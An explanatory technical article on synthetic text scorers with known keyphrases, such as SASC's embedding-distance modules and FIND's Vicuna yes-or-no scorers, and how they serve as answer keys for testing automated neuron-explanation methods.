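# Synthetic text scorers with a known keyphrase as a test of automated interpretability methods

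## What a text-scoring module is and why its explanations are hard to check

Automated interpretability means using one AI model to describe, in ordinary language, what the parts of another model respond to. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019 that is small by present standards, has 307,200 units called neurons, far more than people can study by hand. A description of one unit is usually a short phrase. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of the field by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), gives "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as typical examples. These descriptions are hard to check because nobody has a list of the correct ones.

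Synthetic text scorers are one way to address this problem. Researchers pick a keyphrase, such as "sports" or "math", and build a function that gives high scores to text on that topic and low scores to other text. They then hide the keyphrase and test whether a description method can find it.

### Text modules

The general term "text module" comes from *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023), which defines it as any function that takes a text and returns a single number on a continuous scale. The definition is broad, as the paper's examples show.

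A neuron in a language model is the obvious example, but its output has to be adjusted to fit the definition. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the neuron has a value, its activation, at every token, so a sentence of twelve tokens yields twelve numbers. Averaging them gives the one number that the definition requires, but a neuron that activates strongly on one word can have the same average as one that activates weakly throughout.

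The probability of a particular next token is another text module. After processing a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could follow, so the probability of any given token is a function from texts to numbers.

The third example comes from brain scans rather than from inside a language model. Singh and colleagues used scans of three people who had listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories. For each small region of the brain (a voxel), they fitted a regression that predicts the region's response from the words the person was hearing. A regression needs numbers as input, so they first turned the words into a text embedding, which is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The fitted model accepts any text, including text that no volunteer heard. The module is the fitted model, not the brain,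 so a description of it is at best a hypothesis about the voxel.

None of these examples requires knowing how the module computes its number. A researcher with black-box access can only submit texts and read the resulting numbers, without seeing weights or intermediate steps. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of functions for testing description methods, defends this restriction on the ground that almost every existing automated method includes black-box description as a step or consists entirely of it. A description made this way covers what a module responds to but not how it computes the response. The restriction also makes synthetic tests possible, because a neuron and a hand-written function look the same through black-box access, and a method that works on one can run unchanged on the other.

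### What an automated explanation looks like

An explanation method takes a module and returns a description of it in ordinary language. SASC (Summarize and Score), by Singh and colleagues, is a fairly typical example. It runs many three-word phrases through the module, keeps those with the highest responses, and has a helper model, in their case GPT-3, name what the phrases have in common. For one voxel model, the top phrases included "sliced cucumber", "cut the apples" and "sauteed shiitake", and the description was "food preparation". SASC then has the helper model write new sentences that fit the description and checks whether the module responds to them more strongly than to unrelated sentences.

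Other methods differ in what they show the helper model and how they phrase the request, and their results can differ a good deal too. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* lists what several prompts produced for a single neuron. One gave "phrases implying successful achievement or performance", another gave "verbs followed by adverbs or prepositions", and a third gave conversational phrases or idioms of spoken English. The first explanation is about meaning, the second about grammar and the third about register, and a reader who saw only one of them could take it for a finding.

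### Why nobody can mark the answer

We can't tell which description is right by how well it reads. Feldhus and Kopf note that explanations written by language models are more plausible than other kinds but are not guaranteed to match what the model being explained does. The reason, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), is that many plausible stories can account for any behavior once it has happened, so a method that produces stories will also produce false positives.

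One way to check an explanation is to compare it with a label written by a person. Singh and colleagues compared SASC's descriptions with 31 labels that earlier researchers had written by hand for internal components of BERT, an older language model. They used SASC's explanation score, which measures how much more strongly a module responds to text written to fit a description than to unrelated text, in standard deviations of the module's responses. SASC's description scored higher 61% of the time, with a mean of 1.6 against 1.0 for the human labels. The comparison favors SASC, because SASC chooses among its own candidates by this same score and the human labelers did not.

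For one component in the list, the human label was "Numerical values" and SASC's was "numbers", but these scored −0.21 and −0.08 respectively, meaning that the module responded slightly less to text about numbers than to unrelated text. The person and the machine may have made the same mistake, or both may have been right and the helper model wrote poor test sentences. The data don't show which explanation is correct. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) gives further reasons not to treat earlier human analyses as an answer key. They can be subjective or incomplete, and a language model may have memorized them.

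That leaves the scores that automated methods assign to their own output. In the best-known case, OpenAI had GPT-4 write a description of each GPT-2 neuron and then use the description to predict the neuron's activations. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's summary of the work, reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons got a description that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI added the qualifier "according to GPT-4" to its claim that these descriptions account for most of what activates the neuron strongly.

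In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of these high-scoring descriptions in both directions. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that each description covers, and they collected other sentences on which the neuron fired. On average, only 64% of the words that a description covered activated the neuron (its precision), and the description covered only 50% of what did activate it (its recall). Descriptions paired with random neurons did far worse, so the descriptions had some value. But a combined measure of precision and recall had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's score. The lack of a strong correlation is partly to be expected, because every description in the sample scored between 0.8 and 1, but it means that choosing descriptions scored 0.95 over those scored 0.8 would not have given a reader better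 ones.

Huang and colleagues also show how a wrong description can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and the description is "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong. OpenAI's score used ten text excerpts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five drawn at random. The strong ones all contain "2000", so the description does well on them. The mistake comes to light only if one of the five random excerpts happens to contain "2001". If a share *p* of all excerpts contains it, the chance of that is

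1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ ≈ 5*p*

With "2001" in one excerpt out of a thousand, the score would miss the error about 99.5% of the time.

The common thread, I think it is fair to say of all these checks, is

 the reliance on strongly activating examples. The helper model writes its description from them, and human raters usually judge a description by looking at them. OpenAI's score draws half its material from them. A description that fits those examples and fails elsewhere can therefore satisfy all the checks at once.

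Testing a description on a wider range of inputs, as Huang and colleagues did, is clearly better, but somebody still has to choose the inputs and a measure of fit. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the choice of measure with an imaginary neuron that fires on pictures of dogs and cats and on no other animal. "Animal" has perfect recall, "dog" has perfect precision, and only a measure that penalizes both kinds of error singles out "pet". Of the 18 measures they tested, five reliably gave a description a lower score when it was made too narrow or too broad. Those that failed included correlation on OpenAI's mix of top and random examples, and the difference in mean activation, which is similar to SASC's score.

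Oikarinen and colleagues had to use neurons whose function they already knew to find out which measures pick the right description most often. These included the output units of a classifier, whose meanings the training labels define. Most units have no such label. *DECODE* (2026) notes the same problem for the features of sparse autoencoders, the learned components that much recent work describes in place of neurons. These features have no known correct explanation, and the available measures can disagree about the same description.

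### The argument for known answers

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the meaning first. They build a function that implements it, give the explanation method black-box access to the function, and compare the method's description with the meaning they chose. Schwettmann and colleagues argue that researchers should first test methods on functions whose structure is known in advance, such as those in FIND, because performance is hard to measure on real networks, where the true descriptions are unknown.

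Spelled out, the argument needs these premises:

1. The function really does respond to the keyphrase, with high values for text that fits it and low values for text that does not.
2. The method learns about the keyphrase only through the function's responses.
3. Somebody can tell whether the returned description means the same as the keyphrase.
4. **Thus:** the share of keyphrases that a method recovers measures how well it finds meanings of this kind.

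The test depends mostly on premise 1, that a module responds to the keyphrase it is labeled with. If a module labeled "sports" responds to competition in general, then "competition" is the correct explanation, even though the answer key lists "sports". SASC returned "language" for a module with the keyphrase "ungrammatical", and Singh and colleagues suggest that some failures of this sort may come from modules that represent their keyphrase imperfectly, while others may come from short phrases that cannot show the pattern.

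This makes failures harder to interpret than successes. If a method returns "sports" for the sports module, out of all the phrases it could have returned, that is decent evidence both that the method works and that the module does what its builders intended. A wrong phrase could result from a fault in either the method or the module.

The evidence from a success depends on premise 2, which is easier to violate than it seems. In SASC's default test, the phrases run through each module came from a dataset on that module's topic. A helper model that summarizes phrases from a sports dataset might answer "sports" whatever the module does.

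The conclusion is also limited to "meanings of this kind", because a keyphrase is short and has a name in English. OpenAI warned that real neurons may represent many concepts at once, or concepts that people have no words for. Success with keyphrases does not show that a method would also work on those neurons.

### The first test sets

All three early test sets date from 2023. One is the set of "neuron puzzles" in Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), the full account of OpenAI's neuron work, published on May 9. The puzzles are artificial neurons with a known correct explanation. William Saunders had the initial idea, Henk Tillman built them, and Rajan Troll supplied a human baseline. Schwettmann and colleagues count 19 puzzles. The prompt-tuning study later used them to test its prompts, generating three explanations per puzzle with each prompt and grading them against the correct one.

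Singh and colleagues built 54 synthetic modules, each of which measures how close a text's embedding is to a keyphrase's embedding. Recovering these keyphrases was the main evaluation of SASC, while the puzzles were a side experiment in the OpenAI paper, which Singh and colleagues describe as concurrent work.

Schwettmann and colleagues followed with FIND, a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions, and dismissed both predecessors as "tiny evaluation benchmarks". The comparison slightly overstates FIND's advantage, since 1,000 of its functions are numeric and another 1,000 are operations on strings of letters, such as reversing a word. The functions that correspond to SASC's modules are 140 scorers that each use a language model to judge whether a word belongs with a given concept, plus 60 that combine two concepts. FIND's single-concept set is between two and three times the size of SASC's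 set.

Neither set became a common standard. In November 2025, Feldhus and Kopf cited both among works that take their true concepts from predefined lists, but they still listed a shared benchmark of components with agreed "gold" descriptions as something for the field to build.

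## Building a scorer from a keyphrase and a text embedding

The easiest way to get a text module with a known meaning is to write one in a line of code. The documentation of SASC's code library, as copied on Ecosyste.ms' *imodelsx* page, has a toy module that returns the number of characters in a string. The example runs it on eight strings, the longest being "hippopotamus", "rhinoceros" and "elephant". An explanation of "animals" would fit those strings quite well, but anyone who reads the code can see that it is wrong.

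Scoring text by topic is harder to code than scoring it by length. A function that counts the word "sports" gives zero to "the goalkeeper saved a penalty", and no list of words covers everything people write about sports. Singh and colleagues avoided this problem by using a text embedding to measure how closely a text relates to a topic.

### The construction

The recipe has four steps:

1. Choose a keyphrase *k*, such as "sports".
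2. Run *k* through an embedding model *E* and keep the resulting vector, *E*(*k*).
3. Run each input text *x* through the same model to get *E*(*x*).
4. Return the distance between the two vectors with a minus sign in front.

As a formula:

f(x) = −‖E(x) − E(k)‖

The double bars denote Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the vectors' coordinates. The minus sign makes closer texts score higher. The highest possible score is 0, which the keyphrase itself gets if the model embeds it in the same way as the inputs. Every text with a different vector scores below 0, so a "strong response" from such a module is a number only slightly below 0.

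Building these scorers requires no training or labeled examples. All 54 modules share one embedding model, so a researcher can embed a collection of phrases once and then score it against every keyphrase with little more than a subtraction. However, the embedding model determines everything the scorer gets right or wrong about sports, because its training fixes which texts lie near the chosen word.

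### Instructor

Singh and colleagues used the embedding model Instructor, which Su, Shi and colleagues introduced in *One Embedder, Any Task* (2022). Most embedding models take only a text, but Instructor also takes a short instruction about what the embedding is for. The question "Who sings the song 'Love Story'?" therefore gets one vector for finding duplicate questions and another for sorting questions by topic.

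Instructor puts the instruction before the text and runs the whole string through an encoder, a network that produces one vector per token. It then averages the vectors of the text's tokens, but not the instruction's. The instruction still affects the result because the encoder computes each token's vector using the tokens around it.

Su and colleagues trained the model on 330 datasets, using pairs of texts that belong together and pairs that do not. They measured the similarity *s* of two texts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a text *x* with a matching text *y*⁺, training pushes up the ratio

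exp(s(x, y⁺)/γ) / Σ exp(s(x, y)/γ)

where the sum runs over the matching text and a set of non-matching ones, and γ is a constant that controls how sharply the ratio reacts to differences in similarity. The ratio approaches 1 when the matching text is much closer to *x* than any of the others.

The choice of training pairs matters for a keyphrase scorer. For the classification datasets among the 330, Su and colleagues looked for examples that an older embedding model placed close together. They treated two such examples as a matching pair if they had the same class label and as a non-matching pair if they didn't. Training on the non-matching pairs moves apart the embeddings of texts that look alike but belong to different categories. A scorer that must separate "physics" from "math" needs a similar ability, although placing a sentence near a one-word label is quite different from telling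 two sentences apart.

SASC uses instructor-xl, which has 1.5 billion parameters, with the instruction "Represent the short phrase for clustering:". This follows the template of Su and colleagues, which names a type of text, an optional subject area and an optional purpose. The documentation for *instructorembedding 1.0.1* gives a similar example, "Represent the Medicine sentence for clustering:". Singh and colleagues mention no separate instruction for the inputs. "Short phrase" suits keyphrases and the three-word phrases that SASC starts from, but it fits the full sentences in SASC's scoring step less well.

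### Distance and cosine

Instructor's training compares vectors by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them, while the SASC modules compare them by distance. Whether this makes a difference depends on the vectors' lengths, which neither the training objective nor Instructor's averaging of token vectors fixes. The sample code for Instructor in LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, turns on a setting that rescales every vector to length 1. Singh and colleagues may not have used that setting, so what follows holds only if the vectors have length 1.

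For any two vectors *a* and *b*,

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 a·b

where *a*·*b* is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. With both lengths equal to 1, the first two terms add up to 2 and the dot product equals the cosine, *c*. This leaves

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2c, and so f = −√(2 − 2c)

| Cosine with the keyphrase | Squared distance | Score f |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.447 |
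| 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.632 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.894 |

A higher cosine always gives a higher score, so both measures rank texts in the same order. SASC's first step only selects the phrases with the highest responses, so it would select the same ones with either measure.

Averages are another matter. Between cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 the score falls by 0.185, but between 0.8 and 0.6, twice as wide a gap, it falls by only 0.262. The slope of *f* with respect to *c* is 1 divided by the distance, so a small change in cosine counts for more when a text is already close to the keyphrase. SASC's explanation score is a difference between averages, and here the choice of measure can change the winner. Suppose a helper model writes two sentences for each of two candidate explanations:

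- The sentences for candidate A have cosines of 0.9 and 0.6. Their mean cosine is 0.75 and their mean score is −0.671.
- The sentences for candidate B both have a cosine of 0.76. Their mean cosine is 0.76 and their mean score is −0.693.

If the unrelated sentences score the same for both, B scores higher by cosine and A scores higher by distance. Distance favors a candidate with one very close sentence and one poor one over a candidate whose sentences are all fairly close. The effect is small in this example and will rarely decide between a good explanation and a bad one, but it can decide among SASC's five candidates, which are often near-paraphrases of each other.

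To make averages agree with the cosine, a builder can return the negative *squared* distance, which equals 2*c* − 2. SASC expresses its explanation score in units of the standard deviation σ_f. Doubling every response also doubles σ_f, so the scores would be exactly the same as for a module that returns the cosine itself.

If the vectors don't have unit length, ranking texts by distance can give a different order from ranking them by cosine. If the keyphrase vector has length 1, a text whose vector points in the same direction but has length 2 is at a distance of 1, so it scores −1. A text whose vector has length 1 and a cosine of 0.6 with the keyphrase scores −0.894. The module ranks the second text higher, although the first is a perfect match by angle. Instructor was trained to represent similarity as an angle, so differences in length would be closer to noise than to meaning, and it would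 be better to rescale the vectors to unit length when rebuilding these modules.

### Where the 54 keyphrases came from

The keyphrases originated in *Adapting Language Models for Zero-shot Learning by Meta-tuning* (Zhong, Lee and colleagues, 2021), a project to train a model to classify texts from a description of the category alone. The team gathered 43 existing sets of English texts with category labels, and three members rewrote the 204 labels as 441 yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this abstract about Physics?" and "Does the tweet contain irony?". The work took about 200 hours.

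Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, reused the evaluation part of this collection as 54 tasks, each with texts that belong to a category, texts that do not, and human descriptions of the category (2.2 on average). Their system received samples from both sides and had to describe the difference. The researchers then compared its five best descriptions with the human ones by hand, and for 76% of the tasks at least one was the same or close in meaning. These datasets had therefore served as a test with known answers about a year before SASC, though the system had to explain the difference between two text collections rather than a function.

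Singh and colleagues cut each description down to a keyphrase. The table sets some of their rows beside the matching questions from 2021.

| Question in the 2021 collection | Description in SASC | Keyphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Is this abstract about Physics? | is about physics | physics |
| Does the tweet contain irony? | contains irony | sarcasm |
| Is this text expressing a need for evacuation? | involves a need for people to evacuate | evacuation |
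| Is this news about world events? | is about world news | world |
| Does the question ask for a numerical answer? | asks for a quantity | quantity |
| Is the text objective? | is a more objective description of what happened | unbiased |
| Is the tweet against environmentalist initiatives? | is against environmentalist | environmentalism |

The shortening preserves the full meaning of the physics row, but other rows lose part of theirs. For example, "asks for a quantity" loses the idea of asking, and "is against environmentalist" loses the opposition.

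The 54 rows are less varied than one might expect. Judging by their descriptions, they come from about fifteen of the datasets. Eleven concern emergencies and the aid people need, such as shelter, clean water or rescue. Ten come from a set of tweets for or against five targets (abortion, atheism, climate action, feminism and Hillary Clinton), with one row for each side of each target. Another fifteen are topics of news stories, research abstracts or questions posted online. Five classify questions by the kind of answer they call for. For example, "What sprawling U.S. state boasts the most airports?" belongs under "location". The rest cover subjects such as grammar, spam, insults and film reviews.

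Turning a dataset into a function repairs one weakness of the older test, which is that a human description of a dataset can be wrong. One of the 54 tasks uses a well-known collection of "subjective" and "objective" sentences. The 2022 system described the objective sentences as plot summaries of films and the subjective ones as quotes from film reviews. Zhong and colleagues checked the paper that introduced the collection and found that the system was right. The collection's makers had taken 5,000 snippets from a review site and 5,000 sentences from plot summaries, and several later papers had used the data to test subjectivity without noticing this. The 2022 test would have counted the correct answer "plot summary" against the system.

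A mislabeled dataset cannot make a SASC module's answer key wrong. The function for "unbiased" measures how close a text is to the word "unbiased" in the embedding, whatever the source dataset contains. The answer key can still be wrong if the embedding model places the wrong texts near that word.

### Fifty functions, not fifty-four

The formula contains the keyphrase and the embedding model, and nothing else about the dataset. Two modules with the same keyphrase are therefore the same function, and this happens four times in the list:

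- "Hillary" stands for tweets against Hillary Clinton and for tweets that support her.
- "Environmentalism" stands for tweets against environmentalism and for tweets in favor of it.
- "Health" stands for medical emergencies and for health as a general topic.
- "Computers" stands for computer science abstracts and for everyday questions about computers and the internet.

That leaves 50 distinct functions. Singh and colleagues acknowledge in the caption to their list that some modules share a keyphrase, though the underlying texts differ, but they still report averages over all 54 modules.

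The two "Hillary" modules always return the same score as each other, even for a tweet that attacks her, so no explanation method could learn from the function alone which side it was supposed to represent. The stock of phrases that a method tries on each module can differ, so the pair tests one function under two conditions. The two stocks for "environmentalism" are both small, with 124 and 119 examples. The two for "computers" are much larger and differ in style, with 10,441 research abstracts in one and 7,486 texts from the question site in the other.

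The stock of phrases also affects the explanation score, because SASC divides by σ_f, which it computes from the module's responses over a corpus. The same explanation with the same test sentences gets a lower score when σ_f comes from a corpus over which the responses vary more, even though the module has not changed.

Near-repeats deserve some attention as well. The list has both "sports" and "sports news", and both "derogatory" and "toxic". How different are two such functions? By the triangle inequality, which says that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together, any text *x* satisfies

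|f₁(x) − f₂(x)| ≤ ‖E(k₁) − E(k₂)‖

where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the modules for the keyphrases *k*₁ and *k*₂. The responses can never differ by more than the distance between the keyphrases themselves. If two keyphrases had unit vectors with a cosine of 0.9, their modules would stay within 0.447 of each other on every text in the language. A builder can compute these distances before running anything else, and drop or reword keyphrases that come out too close. With 54 keyphrases there are 1,431 pairs to check, which takes a computer almost no time.

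### What a builder has to decide

A bigger embedding model is not clearly better for a keyphrase scorer. Instructor-xl averages 58.8 over the nine kinds of task that Su and colleagues tested, against 58.4 for the version with 335 million parameters. The smaller model is slightly ahead on clustering, the purpose named in SASC's instruction, at 45.3 to 44.7, and the two are level on judging how similar two sentences are. Training data seems to matter more than size. Su and colleagues observe that embeddings made for search do poorly at judging similarity, and vice versa. A keyphrase scorer's task falls between these two. It compares a label of one or two words with a longer text, as a search engine does, but it is meant to measure closeness of topic rather than whether the text answers a query.

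SASC used one instruction for all 54 modules. This is simple and keeps the modules comparable, but it treats "physics", "good" and "ungrammatical" as the same kind of thing. For film reviews, Su and colleagues used an instruction to represent the sentence "for classifying emotion as positive or negative". In their illustrations, some pairs of sentences with opposite sentiment had similar embeddings without an instruction and less similar ones with it. Naming sentiment in the instruction could probably improve a scorer for "negative". Exact wording matters less. Su and colleagues tried five paraphrases of each instruction and found only small gaps between the best and the worst, because the training data contained a variety of instructions. More detail did help. Average results rose steadily from no instruction, to the dataset name alone, to a word or two about the subject, to the full template.

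Cosine similarity and negative squared distance behave alike as measures of closeness between unit vectors, but plain distance gives different averages. Any of the three is defensible, as long as researchers report which one they used and whether the vectors had unit length, because nobody can reproduce the explanation scores without those details.

A single-word keyphrase makes it easy to judge whether a method has recovered it, but the word may have several senses. In SASC's list, "world" stands for world news and "utility" for the need for power and sanitation, though an economist would read "utility" differently. The embedding model receives only the word, without the intended sense. Embedding the whole description, "is about world news", would specify the sense but make the answer harder to match. One could also embed several phrasings and average the vectors. No result for SASC modules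 bears on this directly, but Zhong and colleagues tried something similar in 2021 with a model that answers yes-or-no questions. Averaging its answers over several wordings of the same question raised their measure of accuracy slightly, by 0.7 percentage points.

Turning the scorer into a yes-or-no classifier requires a cutoff *t*, so that a text counts as on-topic when *f*(*x*) ≥ *t*. SASC doesn't need a cutoff because it works with the highest responses and with averages. On unit vectors, the condition is the same as requiring a cosine of at least 1 − *t*²/2, so a cutoff of −0.632 corresponds to a cosine of 0.8. Nothing in the construction ensures that this cutoff is equally strict for "spam" and "physics". Some keyphrases may lie fairly close to most texts and others far from nearly all of them, in which case a single cutoff would be too loose for the first kind and too strict for the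 second.

A builder can use the source datasets to set a separate cutoff for each keyphrase, since each dataset has texts inside and outside its category. No cutoff is needed to measure only how well a scorer separates the two groups. The 2021 study used the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen text from the category outscores a randomly chosen text from outside it, with ties counted as half. The researchers preferred this measure because accuracy depends heavily on the cutoff. The area depends only on the order of the scores, so for unit vectors it is the same whether the scorer uses distance or cosine.

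### The same device as an embedding

Later work has put closeness to a chosen text to another use. Wang, Shen and Huang (2025), in *LDIR*, wanted text embeddings whose individual numbers a person can read. In an ordinary embedding the 17th number has no stated meaning. In theirs it is the cosine between the input and the 17th of a fixed list of "anchor texts":

e(x) = [cos(E(x), E(a₁)), …, cos(E(x), E(aₙ))]

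Each entry is in effect a SASC module that uses cosine instead of distance, and the complete embedding consists of 200 to 500 such modules. Wang and colleagues drew the anchors from 6.8 million sentences, rather than inventing keyphrases, using farthest point sampling, which builds up a selection of points as far from one another as possible. They did this because similar anchors produce nearly the same number and add little, which is also why near-repeats are a nuisance in SASC's list.

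The results give some idea of how much information such scores carry. On seven standard tests of sentence similarity, 500 anchor scores computed with the embedding model AnglE averaged 82.8, compared with 85.9 for AnglE's own vectors. The choice of embedding model made more difference than the number of anchors. Replacing AnglE with a version of the older Sentence-BERT lowered the average by more than four points, while going from 200 to 500 anchors raised it by less than one. The gap was larger in search, where the anchor scores reached 46.7 and AnglE's own vectors reached 56.2. However, these figures are for hundreds of scores used together, and a SASC module uses only one.

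Wang and colleagues rate the interpretability of their embedding as medium. They place it below embeddings in which each number is a language model's yes-or-no answer to a written question, because overall relatedness to a text is less explicit than an answer. The same limitation applies to a keyphrase scorer. A high value from the "crime" module means that a text is close to the word "crime" in some respect, which could be its topic, its tone or the words that usually appear with "crime", and the score alone does not show which. The question-based embeddings need far more numbers per text, around 10,000, and many calls to a language model to produce them, but a person can read and check the question behind each number.

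## Building a scorer from a language model's yes-or-no judgement

Each of FIND's concept scorers prompts a language model with a yes-or-no question about whether a word is related to the concept, instead of measuring the word's distance from a keyphrase. The builder states the rule in an English sentence, and the score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers.

### The prompt and the formula

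The language model is Vicuna-13B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. Schwettmann and colleagues use the same short prompt for all single-concept functions, changing only the name of the concept. They instruct Vicuna to return 1 if the input is related to the concept and 0 otherwise, with no other text. The prompt ends with the input word.

Before a language model produces a token, it computes a number called a logit for every token it could produce, and a higher logit makes that token more likely. FIND uses the logits of the tokens "1" and "0":

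s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁), where pᵢ = e^(logit of token i)

Suppose the logit is 2 for "1" and 0 for "0". Then p₁ = e² ≈ 7.39 and p₀ = e⁰ = 1, so the score is 7.39/8.39, or about 0.88. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by p₁ gives

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the logit of "1" minus the logit of "0"

Only the difference matters, so logits of 12 and 10 also give 0.88.

The formula uses only the probabilities of "0" and "1". If Vicuna gave "1" a probability of 0.02, "0" a probability of 0.01 and other tokens the remaining 0.97, the score would be 0.67, even though the model would rarely answer with either digit. FIND's code partly guards against this. It has Vicuna write its answer at temperature 0, which means always taking the most likely token, then finds the first 0 or 1 in the answer and reads the probabilities at that position. If the answer contains neither digit, the script stops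 with an error instead of returning a score.

This gives the scorer a natural cutoff, which an embedding scorer lacks. When Vicuna outputs a single digit, that digit is 1 if the score is above 0.5 and 0 if it is below. A classifier can use 0.5 for every concept without fitting a cutoff to data, though Vicuna may still be more biased toward 1 for some concepts than for others.

### Scores near 0 and 1

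Schwettmann and colleagues show a session in which GPT-4 tests words on the function for "road transport". The table lists some of the scores and the logit difference *d* that each implies.

| Word | Score | Implied d |
|---|---|---|
| car | 0.9777 | 3.8 |
| motorcycle | 0.9519 | 3.0 |
| scooter | 0.5351 | 0.1 |
| bicycle | 0.4149 | −0.3 |
| train | 0.1294 | −1.9 |
| airplane | 0.0014 | −6.6 |
| boat | 0.0004 | −7.8 |

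Most words score close to 0 or 1. Of 24 words from the session, 18 scored below 0.002 and three scored above 0.95. Only "scooter", "bicycle" and "train" scored in between, and all three are reasonable borderline cases for road transport.

The formula explains much of this pattern. The score rises from 0.12 to 0.88 between *d* = −2 and *d* = 2, and outside that range it can change only slightly. An embedding scorer doesn't compress extreme values in this way, so it gives a range of scores to texts that differ in how close they are to the keyphrase.

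This difference changes what an average means. If ten inputs average 0.8 on a FIND function, about eight of them probably got a firm yes. With an embedding scorer, a high average could equally come from ten inputs that are all fairly close to the keyphrase. On a FIND function, SASC's explanation score would therefore roughly compare the share of sentences written for the explanation that got a yes with the share of unrelated sentences that did.

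The ranking of the best inputs also depends on small differences, such as 0.9777 for "car" and 0.9763 for "bus". A builder who wants more spread can return *d* instead of *s*. The order of the inputs stays the same, but scores of 0.98 and 0.998 become 3.9 and 6.2. Returning *d* also avoids a rounding problem, since FIND's script rounds to four decimal places and any word with *d* below about −9.9 gets a score of 0.0000. I would not read much into the extra detail, though, because nothing in the session suggests that an airplane is meaningfully closer to road transport than a boat is.

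FIND's score reflects how strongly Vicuna favors "yes" over "no", which isn't quite the same as how closely a word is tied to the concept. For example, "fuel" is only loosely connected to road transport, but the connection is indisputable, so a model could reasonably give it a score near 1.

### The concepts and their combinations

The 140 concepts come from Wikidata, a free database. It records facts through properties, such as a country's capital, and groups those properties by subject area. Schwettmann and colleagues used the group names as concepts. Most are ordinary topics, such as "chess", "banking" and "Greek mythology". Some are single places or organizations, including Louisiana and The New York Times. A few make sense mainly to people who maintain a database, such as "the relationship of an element to its class" and "quantity indicating a percentage".

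FIND's list covers more subjects than SASC's 54 keyphrases but fewer kinds of meaning. Nearly all of FIND's concepts are subject matter, whereas SASC also has keyphrases for tone, opinion and grammar, such as "sarcasm" and "ungrammatical". No concept appears twice in FIND's list, but several overlap heavily, such as "cemeteries and graves" with "burials graves and memorials", and "science" with "natural science".

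Some of the overlap between keyphrases is useful. The list contains "transport" as well as road, rail and air transport, so "transportation" correctly describes one function but is too broad for the other three. To do well on all four, a method has to test text about boats and trains as well as cars, rather than stop at the first topic that fits its best examples.

FIND also has 60 functions that each respond to either of two concepts, such as "winter sports" or "plants and botany". They imitate polysemanticity, a property of real networks in which one neuron responds to several concepts that may be unrelated. Schwettmann and colleagues built them by sampling from the 9,730 possible pairs of the 140 concepts. The prompt has a separate instruction to return 1 for each concept, then an instruction to return 0 otherwise.

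This leaves it to Vicuna to combine the two judgements. The builder could instead run the two single-concept functions separately and combine their scores by a fixed rule, such as taking the higher one. Another option is

s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)

which treats the two answers as independent. For a word that scores 0.4 on each concept, the first rule gives 0.4 and the second gives 0.64. Either rule doubles the number of calls to the model, but the combined function then follows exactly from its parts, and a builder who has checked both parts has much less left to check. The higher-of-two rule works for embedding scorers as well. It should be safer there than embedding the phrase "winter sports or plants", which would produce a single vector with no guarantee of lying near both topics.

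### Choosing between a question and a distance

The main advantage of a yes-or-no scorer is that the builder can control what counts as a match by editing the prompt. For example, replacing "is related to" with "is an example of" should stop a traffic light from counting as road transport. The prompt can also state exceptions. With an embedding scorer, the builder can only reword the keyphrase or the instruction.

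FIND also uses exceptions in another group of 75 functions, which return words instead of scores. These are made from 25 factual relations and two exceptions for each. One function returns the capital of any country, but returns "undefined" for countries in Asia. Schwettmann and colleagues report that Vicuna applied the relations correctly 91.2% of the time on average. So a written rule gives a builder a good deal of control, but the function's output still depends on how Vicuna applies the rule.

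The form of the question seems to matter a lot for a model of this size. As a scorer, Vicuna gave an average of 0.85 to words that people had listed under a concept. But when Schwettmann and colleagues gave the same model a correct description of a function and asked which of three words fit it, Vicuna was right only 39% of the time, against 33% for guessing. GPT-4 was right 96% of the time. Anyone building a scorer with a small model should probably ask it one question about one word at a time.

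The embedding design is better suited to longer inputs. FIND's functions work at the level of words, and its team checked them on words and short concept names. The same prompt could take a paragraph, but the question would become vague. For example, it is unclear whether a story about a divorce is "related to" road transport if the couple argue in a car. Embedding models routinely take phrases and sentences, and SASC needs both. Running SASC on FIND's functions would mean giving them longer inputs than FIND's team tested.

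The difference in compute between the two designs depends on the number of concepts. For a single concept, both need about one pass through a model per input, although Vicuna has almost nine times as many parameters as instructor-xl, the embedding model in SASC. The gap widens quickly with more concepts because embeddings can be reused, while each yes-or-no judgement covers only one phrase and one concept. Scoring 10,000 phrases on 140 concepts takes 10,140 passes with embeddings, one for each phrase and each concept, but 1.4 million with yes-or-no judgements. A small laboratory can still run the yes-or-no design if the method being tested tries only a few dozen words per function, as an interactive agent does. Schwettmann and colleagues ran their experiments on two RTX 3090 gaming graphics cards.

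Both designs are reproducible as long as the model's weights are public. Anyone who hosts version 1.1 of Vicuna-13B can rebuild FIND's functions, and the temperature of 0 removes random sampling. A commercial model would be a riskier choice because of its price and because companies withdraw old versions. For the same reasons, Schwettmann and colleagues decided against using GPT-4 to grade descriptions. In 2023, GPT-4's interface also did not return token probabilities, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. Without them, FIND's formula can't be computed, and the scorer would return only 0 or 1.

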